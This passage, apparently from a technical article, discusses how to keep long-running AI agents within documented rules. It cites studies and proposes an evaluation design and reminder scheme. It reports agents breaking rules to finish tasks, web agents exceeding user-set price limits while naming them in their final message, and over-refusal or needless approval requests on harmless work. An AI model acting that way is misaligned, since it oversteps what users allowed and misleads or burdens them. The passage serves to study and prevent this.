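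An agent is sometimes right to stop before finishing a task. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. The agents broke the rule to finish when the user stayed quiet or just agreed, but stopped and reported back when the user asked for the reason behind each action. Settings that made agents more persistent improved their work on ordinary tasks but increased violations on these impossible ones. An overall completion rate would count the correct stops as failures, so developers should score possible and impossible tasks separately.

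Some agents also break rules that they can still state. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites, and some of the tests involved ordinary limits such as a maximum price. Even when the user stated the limit, two agent configurations exceeded it in 61% and 38.5% of runs. In more than half of those violations, the agent's final message named the limit and reported the booking anyway. Repeating the rule is unlikely to help much in these cases, because the agent can already state it.

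### Comparing schedules at equal safety

None of these studies is a matched-effect comparison, with every way of repeating rules set to the same level of safety. In Shen and colleagues' tests, for example, violations range from under 1% to 35%. A fair experiment would take five steps:

1. Build long tasks, some of which the agent can finish within the rules and some of which it cannot. Use the same model, tools and compaction method throughout.
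2. Test rules stated once, full repeats, temporary copies, short reminders, retrieved rules and a maintained summary. Add a control that inserts neutral text of the same length at the same points, to show how much harm comes from the interruption alone.
3. On practice tasks, adjust the interval, wording or trigger of each method until the agent breaks a rule at no more than 2% of opportunities, both over the whole run and in its last quarter.
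4. Confirm the settings on new tasks. With 1,000 independent opportunities, a measured rate of 2% is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way.
5. Compare safe completions, correct stops, needless refusals, steps, delay, and full-price and cached tokens.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) already provides most of the scoring a developer would need to compare schedules. It sorts agent runs, which average 14.7 turns, into safe completions, correct refusals, unsafe completions, over-refusals and unclear cases. The paper uses these categories to compare models.

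Until someone runs this experiment, the most sensible design is to keep the full rules in a protected system message and add the one relevant rule, word for word, just before an action it governs. The software can remove that copy after the turn. This costs little, keeps the cache intact and comes closest to the restated rules that worked in Shen and colleagues' tests. Repeating the full rules at intervals makes more sense when the software cannot identify risky actions, and a temporary copy is then usually cheaper than a permanent one.

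Developers can tell from the agent's logs when the design needs to change. A falling share of cached tokens means something is altering earlier text. More abandoned tasks or requests for approval on harmless work suggest the reminders are too broad or too frequent. If the agent mentions the rule and then breaks it, more reminders are unlikely to help, and the developer should block the action in the software.
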